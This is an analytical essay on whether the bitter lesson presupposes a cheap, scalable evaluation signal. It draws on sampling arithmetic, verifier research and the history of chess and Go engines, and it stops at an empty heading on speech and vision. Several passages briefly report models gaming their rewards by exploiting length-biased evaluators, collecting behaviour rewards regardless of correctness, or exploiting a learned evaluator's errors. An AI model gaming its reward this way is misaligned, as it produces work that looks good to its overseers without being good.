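# Whether the bitter lesson presupposes a scalable evaluation signal

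## What the bitter lesson claims and what it leaves unsaid

The bitter lesson is the observation that in the history of artificial intelligence (AI), methods that can use ever more computation have beaten methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of a particular domain in the long run. The name comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. Researchers often cite the essay as a reason to prefer scale over clever design.

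How widely that advice applies may depend on how easily a machine can score its attempts, which the essay does not discuss. A program that plays a million games of Go gets a win-or-loss result after each one. A company that reorganises its management may wait years to find out whether the change helped, and its managers may still disagree. If general methods succeeded because machines could score their attempts so easily, the lesson applies more narrowly than its wording suggests. But if cheap computation explains their success, alone or together with data, easy scoring may not be a separate condition.

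### The argument of the essay

Sutton contrasts two ways of building a system. The first uses general methods, which are search and learning procedures that can use more computation without new human knowledge of the domain. The second uses hand-built knowledge, which is the rules, features or structure that researchers put into a system from their own understanding, such as a linguist's inventory of speech sounds.

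Sutton bases the lesson on four historical observations. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher. In the long run it plateaus and even hinders further progress. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, scaling up search and learning. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because in each of them this approach beat the one researchers had favoured.

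Sutton writes that the "ultimate reason" for this is Moore's law, or more exactly the continued exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation. Researchers mostly work as if the computation available to them were constant, in which case using human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve performance. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it pull ahead. Sutton grants that using human knowledge and using more computation need not conflict, but he thinks they do in practice, because time spent on one is taken from the other, researchers become attached to their own approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

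According to Sutton, the two methods that seem to scale without limit are search (trying many candidates and pursuing the promising ones) and learning (adjusting a system based on examples or experience). He therefore advises researchers to stop building in simple accounts of space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, because he considers the contents of minds endlessly complex. They should build in only "meta-methods", procedures that can find and capture this complexity.

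Sutton draws this comparison from the historical record, and his essay does not prove that the pattern must continue. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also restates the lesson as a tendency: approaches that scale with computation "tend to outperform" those that rest on domain knowledge. Sutton ranks two ways of attacking a problem but does not claim that the better one will solve it.

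The time scale is also vague. The science writer Michael Nielsen complains that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a great deal of expert knowledge. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that the approach of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player, would have lost badly to Deep Blue that year. He considers the lesson a heuristic to keep in mind rather than a reliable argument for all circumstances.

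Many readers have taken the bitter lesson as a stronger claim. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* distinguishes a "soft" reading, that approaches relying on computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge, from a "hard" reading, that scale is all you need. The four observations support only the soft reading, although Sutton's remark that leveraging computation is "the only thing that matters in the long run" lends the hard one some support. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) objects that the hard version leaves critical conditions unstated and relies on readers to share its assumptions.

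### What the essay does not mention

Scoring could be one of those conditions. The words "reward", "objective" and "verification" don't appear in the essay, which is odd because the author's field, reinforcement learning, is defined by reward.

Sutton comes closest to discussing evaluation in the paragraph on Go, where he says that it was also important to learn a value function through self-play, in which a program plays against itself. A value function scores a position by estimating how well things will turn out from there. However, Sutton presents it as an example of learning and does not discuss what the program learned it from. He also hints at evaluation in his closing advice, where he calls it essential that the meta-methods "can find good approximations". To do this without human help, a procedure needs some way to tell good approximations from bad ones, which Sutton does not specify.

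Elsewhere in the essay, Sutton describes success by comparing finished systems, as when he writes that statistical speech recognisers "won out" and that modern vision networks "perform much better". People may make such comparisons once a year, whereas a search procedure has to compare candidates thousands or millions of times before there is a finished system. Sutton clearly assumes that people can rank finished systems, but it is much harder to tell whether he also assumes a score that the procedure can consult at every step.

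Sutton's remark about speech recognition is equally open to interpretation. He writes that massive computation became available and "a means was found to put it to good use". The means could be an algorithm, a collection of recorded speech or a measure of error to train against. The essay barely discusses data beyond mentioning "huge training sets" in the same paragraph, so a reader who thinks the lesson is mainly about data also has to supply most of the argument.

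It is also unclear whether a score would count as hand-built knowledge. Sutton's list of things not to build in does not include objectives, but somebody has to decide what success is, and that can take considerable expertise. Sergey Levine, who accepts the lesson, writes in *Understanding the World Through Action* (2021) that methods that learn without human labels still often need considerable human insight, much of it domain-specific, to design the objective. According to ICLR Blogposts, some readers conclude that the researcher's remaining job is to define problems and evaluate solutions. If so, researchers still supply human knowledge, but they use it to score the system rather than build it.

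### The vocabulary of scoring

An evaluation signal is any number or verdict that tells a search or learning procedure how good an attempt was. In the children's game of hot and cold, the calls of "warmer" and "colder" are an evaluation signal for the child who is looking. A loss is a signal that a learner tries to minimize, and it usually measures error. For example, a forecaster who predicts 20 degrees on a day that reaches 17 has a loss of 3. A reward is a score that a reinforcement-learning system learns to increase.

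Value functions are useful when rewards come late, as they often do. Sutton and Barto explain in *Reinforcement Learning* that we value situations according to how much reward we expect to follow them. In one example, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches its goal, so the value function it learns amounts to an estimate of the time remaining.

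A verifier is a procedure that judges whether a proposed answer is correct, such as checking a finished sudoku row by row. Sudokus are slow to solve but trivial to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on AI researcher Jason Wei's website, describes the same difference in many other tasks.

Most of the signals that people use in daily life would be useless to a machine that makes millions of attempts. A scalable evaluation signal is one that

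1. is cheap per attempt,
2. is available in great volume,
3. needs no fresh human work for each attempt, and
4. still tracks the real goal when a system optimises against it.

Mathematics problems with known answers nearly meet all four conditions. *BV-Blend* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives much the same reasons for working in that domain. A program can extract the final answer, put it in a standard form and check it against the correct one. This can be done at low cost on large test sets, and it reduces the need for human annotators or trained judges, whose biases a model might exploit.

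The third condition allows human work done in advance. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two common arrangements. In one, each task comes with its own reference answer or test suite. In the other, developers use human judgments to train a learned evaluator, a model that can then score any number of attempts. Neither needs a person during scoring, but the first needs a new reference answer or test suite for every new task, while the learned evaluator can be reused.

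Reusability helps little if the fourth condition fails. Creative writing and open-ended dialogue have no explicit ground truth, and *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) reports that developers there rely largely on evaluators trained on human preferences. These evaluators are inexpensive and can run indefinitely, but they tend to give longer answers higher marks, and models trained against them exploit this tendency. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a related problem. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that looked an answer up from one that guessed it from memory, so the designer adds rewards for good research behaviour. If the total reward is a simple sum of one outcome reward and four behaviour rewards, the agent can collect the behaviour rewards whether or not its answer is right.

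*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, on Wei's site, has a similar list of five properties that make a task easy to train on: agreement about what a good solution is, fast checking, many checks at once, low noise, and a continuous scale for ranking solutions. Fast and simultaneous checking correspond to low cost and high volume. Low noise is close to the fourth condition but weaker, because a score can correlate well with quality among ordinary attempts and stop doing so once a system is optimized to raise the score.

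### Three senses of "presupposes"

Does the bitter lesson presuppose a signal of this kind? The word "presupposes" can carry three different claims.

In the conceptual sense, search and learning cannot run without some score. A search needs one to prefer one candidate to another, and a learner needs a measure of error to determine how to change. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton now counts evaluation, along with variation and selective retention, among the steps of all discovery, including search and reinforcement learning. But the score need not be easy to produce, plentiful or accurate for the procedure to run; even random numbers would do. Almost any task can be given some score, so the conceptual requirement excludes almost none.

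In the explanatory sense, the claim is that past successes happened because good scores existed. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025), a blog post, comes close to saying so. It argues that the fields Sutton cites have objectives that are easy to quantify, since victory in chess or Go is clear, speech can be matched directly to written text, and people can easily label most images. This could be an accurate description of those fields without explaining their successes. As an explanation, it competes with Sutton's own, the falling price of computation, though the two may partly answer different questions. Checkmate was as easy to recognise in 1960 as in 1997, so scoring cannot explain why the breakthrough in chess came when it did, but cheaper computation can. Computation became cheaper for every field at once, however, so something else must explain why breakthroughs came earlier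 in some fields than in others. That might be scoring, data, or the difficulty of the problem.

The explanatory claim can be made about the field as a whole. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* holds that machine learning has advanced mainly through competitive leaderboard climbing. This is weaker support than it looks, because a leaderboard ranks finished systems, which may have learned from a quite different signal.

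In the scope sense, the lesson fails where scalable signals are missing, which is a prediction about tasks outside Sutton's four examples. Marcus (2020) raised the underlying worry early, objecting in *The Next Decade in AI* that the examples come from closed-ended domains and that winning at Go is very different from interpreting a news story or improvising an air filter for the Apollo 13 astronauts. But he did not frame the objection in terms of scoring, and he illustrated it with the errors of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that its successors have long since surpassed. The economist Brad DeLong, reposting Sutton's essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), asked what range of problems the lesson holds for and left the question open.

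*The bitter lesson boundary is a gradient, not a binary* grades tasks by how well their results can be checked, from exact tests that are easy to run, through proxy scores, user feedback and delayed outcomes, to no check. It describes the lesson as strongest for tasks with exact tests and weakest for tasks with no check. This is a note on a personal website, and it describes the idea that such a scale can predict where the lesson applies as still conjecture.

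Better-known evidence comes from verifier's law, which says that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* supports this by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and have been solved so far. But it also says that a benchmark without the first four properties it lists would be unlikely to become popular, so the sample leaves out most of the cases that would test the claim. The law is also about AI progress in general, and does not mention the bitter lesson or compare general methods with hand-built knowledge.

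The lesson's scope may have other limits. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen quotes, thinks the lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Nielsen adds that nobody builds pocket calculators with deep learning. A calculator's output is easy to check, so easy scoring cannot be enough to give general methods the advantage. The claim about scope has to be that easy scoring is necessary for that advantage.

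That claim is hard to test. The lesson is comparative, so it fails only where hand-built knowledge keeps its lead, and we can tell whether that has happened only if we can judge the results. The informative cases are therefore tasks whose results can be judged reliably, but only slowly or expensively, such as designing a new diet, where testing a proposal takes years even though making one takes a moment.

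### The two readings

The verifiability reading combines the explanatory sense with the scope sense. On this reading, the bitter lesson is true because, and only where, a machine can score outcomes at scale. In Sutton's examples, more computation led to progress because the scores were accurate and easy to compute. Without such scores, more computation will not reliably displace hand-built knowledge.

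The compute-and-data reading holds that growth in computation, or in computation and data together, explains the lesson, and that scoring is not a separate condition. On this reading, the lesson stops applying where computation or data runs out. Levine's *Understanding the World Through Action* reads Sutton this way, as saying that large amounts of computation and data tend to beat manually engineered assumptions. ICLR Blogposts credit the success of language models to the scale of human data as well as to computation. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* combines this emphasis on data with one on scoring. It points to easily quantified objectives and also insists that the lesson depends on high-quality data.

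## How search and learning use a score, and what more computation buys without a reliable one

The two readings disagree about whether scoring is a separate condition, and the answer depends on how search and learning use a score. In both processes, a procedure repeatedly proposes something, obtains a score for it, and then keeps it, drops it or adjusts itself. More computation allows more repetitions, and each one needs another score.

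### Three versions of the loop

In game-tree search, a program works through its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth, then scores the positions where it stops. If the game has ended there, the rules give the score. Otherwise, a value function estimates it. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side chooses what is best for itself. Suppose the program has two moves. After move A, the opponent can steer the game to a position worth +5 or −3 to the program, and after move B to one worth +1 or +2. The opponent would choose −3 after A and +1 after B, so the program plays B.

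The number of scores a program needs grows quickly with the depth of its search. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking four moves ahead (two by each side) leads to 30⁴ = 810,000 positions. Programs can skip many of these, because some lines of play cannot affect the choice of move, but they still need far more scores than a person could give. The scores also have to be accurate, because the wider a program searches, the more likely it is to find a position that its value function overrates and play toward it.

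In gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, the proposal is a setting of the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The loss measures how far that output is from a target. Calculus gives the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes as a parameter changes, and the procedure moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, a model might multiply its input by a single parameter, w. When w is 2 and the input is 3, the model predicts 6. If the right answer is 9, the squared error is (6 − 9)² = 9. The slope is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so w should increase. With a step size of 0.01, w becomes 2.18, the prediction becomes 6.54 and the squared error falls to about 6.1.

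Training requires a score each time it uses an example, which can happen billions of times in a large run. Each score requires a target, which is already in the text when a model learns to predict the next word, but in other cases people may have to write the targets.

In reinforcement learning, the system makes an attempt, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to high rewards, so it doesn't need a target. For example, a language model might write eight solutions to a maths problem, of which two are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. One common scheme subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward. Training then pushes the model towards the choices in the correct solutions with a strength of 0.75, and away from those in the wrong ones with a strength of 0.25.

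A reward requires only a way to judge a completed attempt, but it carries little information. Each attempt gets one score, which applies to all the thousands of words in a long solution. If all eight solutions are wrong, every adjustment to the model is zero, so it learns nothing from them.

### A checker and five hundred attempts

Repeated sampling is the simplest version of the loop. A developer asks a model the same question many times, checks the answers and submits one that passes. Because the model doesn't learn during this process, it is easy to separate the contribution of the computation from that of the checker.

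Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time. The chance that 500 independent attempts are all wrong is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so coverage, the chance that at least one is right, is about 99.3%. A perfect checker finds the right answer whenever there is one, so the developer succeeds about 99.3% of the time. Without a checker, the developer has to pick an answer at random and succeeds 1% of the time, the same as with one attempt.

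Now suppose the checker passes every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Of the 500 attempts, about 5 are right and 495 are wrong, and about 25 of the wrong ones pass, so only 16.8% of the accepted answers are right. Drawing thousands more samples doesn't raise that share, because the checker accepts right and wrong answers in the same proportion as before. If the checker passes only 0.1% of wrong answers, about 91% of the accepted ones are right.

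Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. If the developer draws N attempts and picks at random among the accepted ones, the chance of success is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts anything, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor, a/s, doesn't depend on N. For the model that is right 1% of the time, the formula gives these success rates:

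| Checker | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.6% | 39.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Passes 0.1% of wrong answers | 9.5% | 38.6% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| Passes 5% of wrong answers | 7.7% | 16.0% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| None (random pick) | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

More computation raises coverage, but the checker limits the success rate. With 10 attempts, even the checker that passes 5% of wrong answers comes fairly close to a perfect one, so a developer who tested only a few attempts might expect success to keep growing with more.

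Rejecting right answers usually does less damage than accepting wrong ones. A checker that rejects half of the right answers but never passes a wrong one only doubles the number of attempts needed. If it also passes 5% of wrong answers, however, rejecting half of the right ones cuts the ceiling from 16.8% to 9.2%. Both kinds of error are common. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, can miss unusual cases, and that checkers for maths benchmarks often accept only some of the valid answers.

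The ceiling also depends on the model. If a better model solved the problem 10% of the time and the checker still passed 5% of wrong answers, 69% of the accepted answers would be right. Developers can therefore raise the ceiling without changing the checker by using computation to train a better model. This is a point in favour of the compute-and-data reading, but it assumes that a better model's mistakes are no harder to spot.

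### How much repeated sampling achieved

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on five benchmarks. They drew 10,000 attempts per problem on two sets of maths word problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), on maths problems written for the proof checker Lean, and on competitive programming problems from CodeContests. They drew 250 attempts per issue on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from GitHub projects.

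Coverage rose for almost every model. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and the even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Coverage often grew predictably, with its logarithm roughly following a power law in the number of attempts.

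The exception was the Pythia models, which solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because they had seen little code in training. Sampling is only practical when a model already produces right answers now and then, even though in theory any model that gives every possible text some chance will eventually write the right one.

GSM8K and MATH have no automatic tool for checking answers to new problems. Brown and colleagues used the known answers to measure coverage, then tested three ways of choosing among the attempts without using those answers: taking the most common answer, taking the one a learned evaluator scored highest, and combining the two. For Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a hundredfold increase in computation, from 100 attempts to 10,000, raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. It raised the accuracy of the best of the three methods by less than one percentage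 point, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Majority voting was bound to level off, since an answer that appears once in a thousand attempts never wins a vote. The learned evaluator had a better chance of selecting such an answer. When Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers to GSM8K problems, they found that over 90% contained valid reasoning. Most of the correct answers were therefore not lucky guesses, and a better evaluator would have had valid reasoning to detect.

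Iyengar later reanalysed the same samples, confirmed the gap, and found that part of it arises because the problems differ greatly in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average MATH problem 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage, but actual coverage was 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. The calculation with 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is right for one problem with a known success rate, but it would be far too optimistic for a benchmark whose average success rate is 1%.

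Better selection methods now exist. Iyengar reports that choosing answers by a combined score from many learned evaluators gave a correct answer 86–93% of the time on a set of 500 MATH problems, but did worse than a single language model acting as judge on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Using more computation for selection doesn't reliably close the gap between the selected answers and the best ones available. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested two selection methods on programming problems with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Accuracy levelled off as computation increased, whatever the number of candidates. On problems from a 2025 maths competition, a significant gap remained.

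### When wrong answers pass

On the programming benchmarks, Brown and colleagues could turn coverage directly into success because test suites checked every attempt. But the same tests also defined success, so a faulty program that passed them would count as correct without anyone noticing the error.

The tests did have faults. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had test suites that gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same program. In CodeContests, the tests rejected supposedly correct solutions to 35 of the 122 problems that Brown and colleagues examined.

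In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first known as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested models on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each set has an original version and an extended one with many more tests. The researchers used the original tests as the checker and the extended tests to judge whether a program was actually correct. For most models, they drew at least 200 attempts per task on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP.

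Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers, but the original tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers.

This limits how far sampling can make up for a weak model. If a strong model is right 90% of the time on its first attempt, and only 85% of a weak model's passing answers are right, no amount of sampling will let the weak model match it. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models could not match a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o by resampling, even with an infinite budget. Poor tests on some of the tasks caused most of the effect.

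They also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong answer does harm, for example because a company installs a program with a hidden bug. When a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though computation was treated as free. When wrong answers did enough harm, it was best to make no attempts.

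An answer accepted on a later attempt is more likely to be wrong, even though the model doesn't change, because the tasks that remain after several failures are mostly the hard ones. In Stroebl and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 8B, about 58% of the tasks are easy, and the model solves these 87% of the time and the others 13% of the time. The tests accept a quarter of wrong answers, so an accepted answer is right 96% of the time on an easy task but 37% of the time on a hard one. The chance that a task is hard rises from 42% before the first attempt to 83% after one rejected attempt.

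The low optimal number of attempts depends on the assumed penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, further attempts eventually stop helping but never hurt. For some models, such as Code Llama, the risk also rose slowly enough to justify many more attempts. The experiments cover only short programming tasks with tests written by people, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and applies to any checker that passes a fixed share of wrong answers.

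Iyengar reanalyzed the same data, this time measuring the share of a model's wrong answers that pass. This share was higher for stronger models. On HumanEval, it ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result because a strong model makes few mistakes, although those it makes are subtle. If a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong answers pass, 97% of its accepted answers are right. If another is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong answers pass, the figure is 88%.

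So a better model raises the ceiling, but by less than it would if its mistakes were as easy to spot as a weaker model's. The finding also bears on the fourth condition for a scalable evaluation signal, that it still tracks the real goal under optimisation. A test suite that catches nearly all the errors of one generation of models may miss a third of those of a later one. People then have to write better tests, unless a machine can. In Iyengar's data, adjusting the pass mark for each model removed the effect for learned evaluators, which give a score instead of a pass or fail.

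### Learning from verdicts or from examples

Repeated sampling leaves the model unchanged. Training changes it, and a model that has learned to solve problems might not need a checker to sort its answers. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training a language model to make good use of long answers.

They call a method verifier-based if it uses verdicts on the model's own attempts, either for reinforcement learning or for search. The verdicts can be marks of right or wrong, or scores from a learned evaluator. A verifier-free method uses no verdicts and trains the model to imitate solutions written by an expert, which may be a person, a stronger model or a search procedure.

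In the theory, the model has a budget of H tokens per problem. The reward is zero until the model reaches a correct solution, after which it earns one point for every token left in the budget. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a model that solves the problem after 200 earns about 800 points. The reward therefore favours quick, correct solutions.

The result needs two assumptions about the base model, which both methods start from. Its solutions to the same problem must vary widely in how many tokens they need (heterogeneity), and it must have a reasonable chance of producing a solution that scores clearly above its average (anti-concentration). The expert must also behave fairly similarly to the base model, because a model trained to imitate a very different expert may simply memorise it.

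A model trained to imitate correct solutions does worse when those solutions vary. Some go straight to the answer and others wander, and without rewards, nothing in its training favors the direct ones. A model trained with rewards can identify the attempts that did better than average and produce more like them.

Setlur and colleagues prove that, with n training samples, any verifier-free method can fall short of the best expert by an amount of order H/√n. A simple verifier-based method falls short by at most about H/n. It trains an evaluator on n marked attempts, then chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic evaluator consistent with the marks.

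If the number of samples, n, grows in proportion to answer length, H, the gap between the methods grows as √H. Ignoring constants, when H and n are both 10,000, the imitator falls short by 100 points and the verifier-based method by 1. When both are 40,000, the shortfalls are 200 and 1, so quadrupling both roughly doubles the gap.

These are points of reward, however, and the maximum reward is H. A shortfall of 100 out of 10,000 is 1%, while 200 out of 40,000 is 0.5%. The square-root law alone therefore doesn't imply a growing difference in the share of problems solved. Setlur and colleagues argue separately that the best expert can keep improving at large budgets only by solving new problems, so a method that stays close to it must solve them too.

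They tested the theory first on an artificial task, in which a small language model had to write a hidden sequence of five tokens somewhere in its answer. Reinforcement learning made better use of longer answers than imitation and nearly matched the expert. At the largest budgets it fell slightly behind, probably because the learned evaluator became less accurate and the model exploited its errors. Imitation did better than reinforcement learning when the base model's solutions varied little.

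The tests on MATH used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The imitators learned from sequences of wrong attempts that ended in a correct one. The verifier-based method drew several answers and submitted the one that a trained evaluator ranked highest. It was about eight times as efficient with tokens as imitation and six times as efficient with training data. It also beat s1, a model that other researchers had trained on solutions from Google's Gemini, at the same token budget. On problems where solutions varied little, imitation again did better.

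These comparisons are somewhat indirect. Reinforcement learning required too much computation at this scale, so the verifier-based approach instead sampled many short answers and selected among them. The imitation-trained models produced one long answer, and that difference alone could explain some of the advantage.

The theorem establishes that, for any reward of the kind described, there is at least one base model for which the verifier-based method wins by this margin. It doesn't cover every model or task, but it is relevant in practice because Setlur and colleagues measured real models and found that they roughly meet the assumptions.

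The verifier-free methods still depend on evaluation. Every expert solution in the theory reaches the right answer, so someone or something must have judged it beforehand. A common way to produce such solutions is to sample from the base model and keep the correct ones, which requires a checker. Imitation also uses a loss that measures how far the model's output is from the expert's. The theorem therefore compares two ways of supplying evaluation, as verdicts on the model's own attempts or as examples already known to be good, and does not cover learning without either.

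The comparison also treats one verdict and one expert solution as equally hard to obtain, but which is harder depends on the field. Marking a maths answer by computer takes almost no effort, whereas writing out a solution takes time. The reverse is often true of essays, because libraries hold many good ones but there is no easy and reliable way to mark a new one. In such a field, imitation may be the better choice even if it uses data less efficiently.

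### Borrowing a score from another problem

In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) report large gains on problems for which the model had no checker, a result that seems to contradict the ceiling. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on competitive programming problems that it solved sometimes but less than 70% of the time.

The method trains two versions of the model for each target problem. A proposer generates related but easier problems, and a solver tries to solve them. For example, if the target involves finding the largest common divisor of certain groups of numbers, the proposer may first generate the problem of finding the largest number that divides at least K items in a list. For each problem, the proposer also writes a solution program and a set of test inputs. Running that program on the inputs produces the correct outputs, and the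 solver receives a reward of 1 if its own program gives the same outputs on all the tests.

The proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds on half of its attempts, and zero when the solver always succeeds or always fails. This avoids the waste when all eight solutions in a group are wrong. Training never uses the tests for the target problem. After training, the share of correct answers among eight attempts at the target problem rose by 35 percentage points, without any filtering of the answers.

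This is an exception to the idea that computation is useless without a checker for the problem at hand. The ceiling in the sampling example applies to a fixed model, whereas here the computation improved the model. But that improvement relied on another score, since a Python interpreter, which takes almost no computation to run, graded every attempt at an invented problem. The evaluation signal was missing only for the target problem and was plentiful elsewhere in the field.

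The gains also disappeared when the model initially had almost no chance of solving the target problem. Yoshiyama and colleagues tested only programming, where an invented problem can come with its own answer key. To use the same method elsewhere, a developer would need an equally easy way to grade the practice problems, and practising on them would have to help with the target problem.

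## What scored the systems in chess, Go, speech and vision

In two of Sutton's four examples, chess and Go, the winning systems were scored by who won each finished game, which a program can work out from the rules. In the other two, speech recognition and computer vision, people first had to supply the right answers. This difference affected how much work each score took, how many scores a system could get, and whether more computation could produce more of them.

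### Deep Blue's position score

Most lines of play that Deep Blue searched ended before checkmate or a draw, so it usually scored them with a hand-made value function. Its designers tried to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books. They added terms to counter the known weaknesses of chess computers, and allowed for extra hardware in case new weaknesses appeared. Typical terms in chess programs give points for a well-protected king or for a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop. The designers also had to decide how much each term should count.

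Building Deep Blue's evaluation function took a great deal of expert work, but scoring a position then took almost no time. The machine had 480 special chess chips and searched an average of 200 million positions a second. A person who spent ten seconds on each position would need about 63 years, without sleep, to score the positions it searched in one second.

Sutton credits Deep Blue's 1997 win to "massive, deep search" and says it dismayed researchers who had tried to use the special structure of chess. This is a fair comparison of Deep Blue with its rivals, but most of the scores in its search came from human knowledge of chess. Deep Blue therefore shows that hand-built knowledge can supply the quickly computed score that search depends on, which is in some tension with Sutton's advice to build in only general methods.

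### Self-play in Go

A finished game of Go is no harder for a program to score than a finished game of chess, but an unfinished one is harder to judge. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead, while Go has no equally simple guide. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, Go is so subtle that no scientist found successful heuristics (rules of thumb) for it. Programs had to learn how to judge positions, either from databases of games or from self-play.

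This may be one reason the breakthrough in Go came about 20 years after the one in chess. Another is that Go has far more legal moves in a typical position, so a program can't search as deeply with the same amount of computation.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that first beat a world champion at Go, learned largely from millions of moves by human experts. The moves came from the experts' own games, so DeepMind didn't have to pay anyone to produce them. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. It was given only the rules and started with random moves. After playing 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion.

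AlphaGo Zero used a single neural network both to suggest moves and to predict the winner. Before each move, it spent about 0.4 seconds running 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network's suggestions and predictions. Training then adjusted the network so that its suggestions came closer to the moves the simulations had favored, and its predictions closer to the actual results.

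The 4.9 million games amount to about 19 finished games a second, and no human had to judge the results. Each result could also serve as the target for every position in its game. If games averaged 200 moves, which is only a guess, the results provided targets for 980 million positions, and the program ran about 1.6 trillion simulations to choose its moves. Nearly all the scores in those simulations were the network's own estimates. Relatively few scores came from the rules, but those scores kept the estimates tied to who actually won.

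DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used the same approach for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Learning to Play* credits it as the first to show that a game program could be both general and strong. It slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go without using the board's symmetries, which is good evidence for the bitter lesson. However, a program can work out the result of each of these games from its rules, so the learning method that worked for all three had an exact scorer in each.

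### Fewer scores or better ones

AlphaZero was also stronger than Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, while examining far fewer positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish searched 70 million.

If every position had 30 legal moves and a program examined them all, searching 1/875 as many positions would reduce its search depth by only about two moves, since 30² = 900. Skipping irrelevant lines could increase the difference to about four moves. A sufficiently accurate value function can make up for this because it rates a position as good or bad before the search reaches the consequences.

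Stockfish later regained the lead by improving how it scored positions. In his blog post *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, Drew Breunig recounts that in 2019 Stockfish had an excellent search but was limited by its handwritten value function. A rival program, Leela, had started with only the rules and learned chess by playing at enormous scale. The Stockfish team borrowed Leela's learning techniques to train a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest. With this network in its search, Stockfish beat Leela. By Breunig's account, it has been the top program since 2020 and can run on a phone.

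Breunig considers this a counterexample to the bitter lesson because a small, specialised program beat a larger one that relied more on computation. But the Stockfish team replaced hand-built knowledge with learning, as Sutton would have advised, and the program still depends on search, which Sutton counts as a general method. The result is a better objection to the "hard" reading of the lesson, that scale is all you need. A small network scores positions faster, so the program can examine more of them, and in this case that helped more than a larger network's evaluations would have.

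Both programs had the same precise rule for who won, so the episode doesn't help decide whether scoring is a separate condition. It does show that even when the final result takes little computation to determine, programmers still have to decide how much computation to spend on each intermediate score. People who know the game and the hardware may make that choice better than a general recipe would.

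### Transcripts and labelled images

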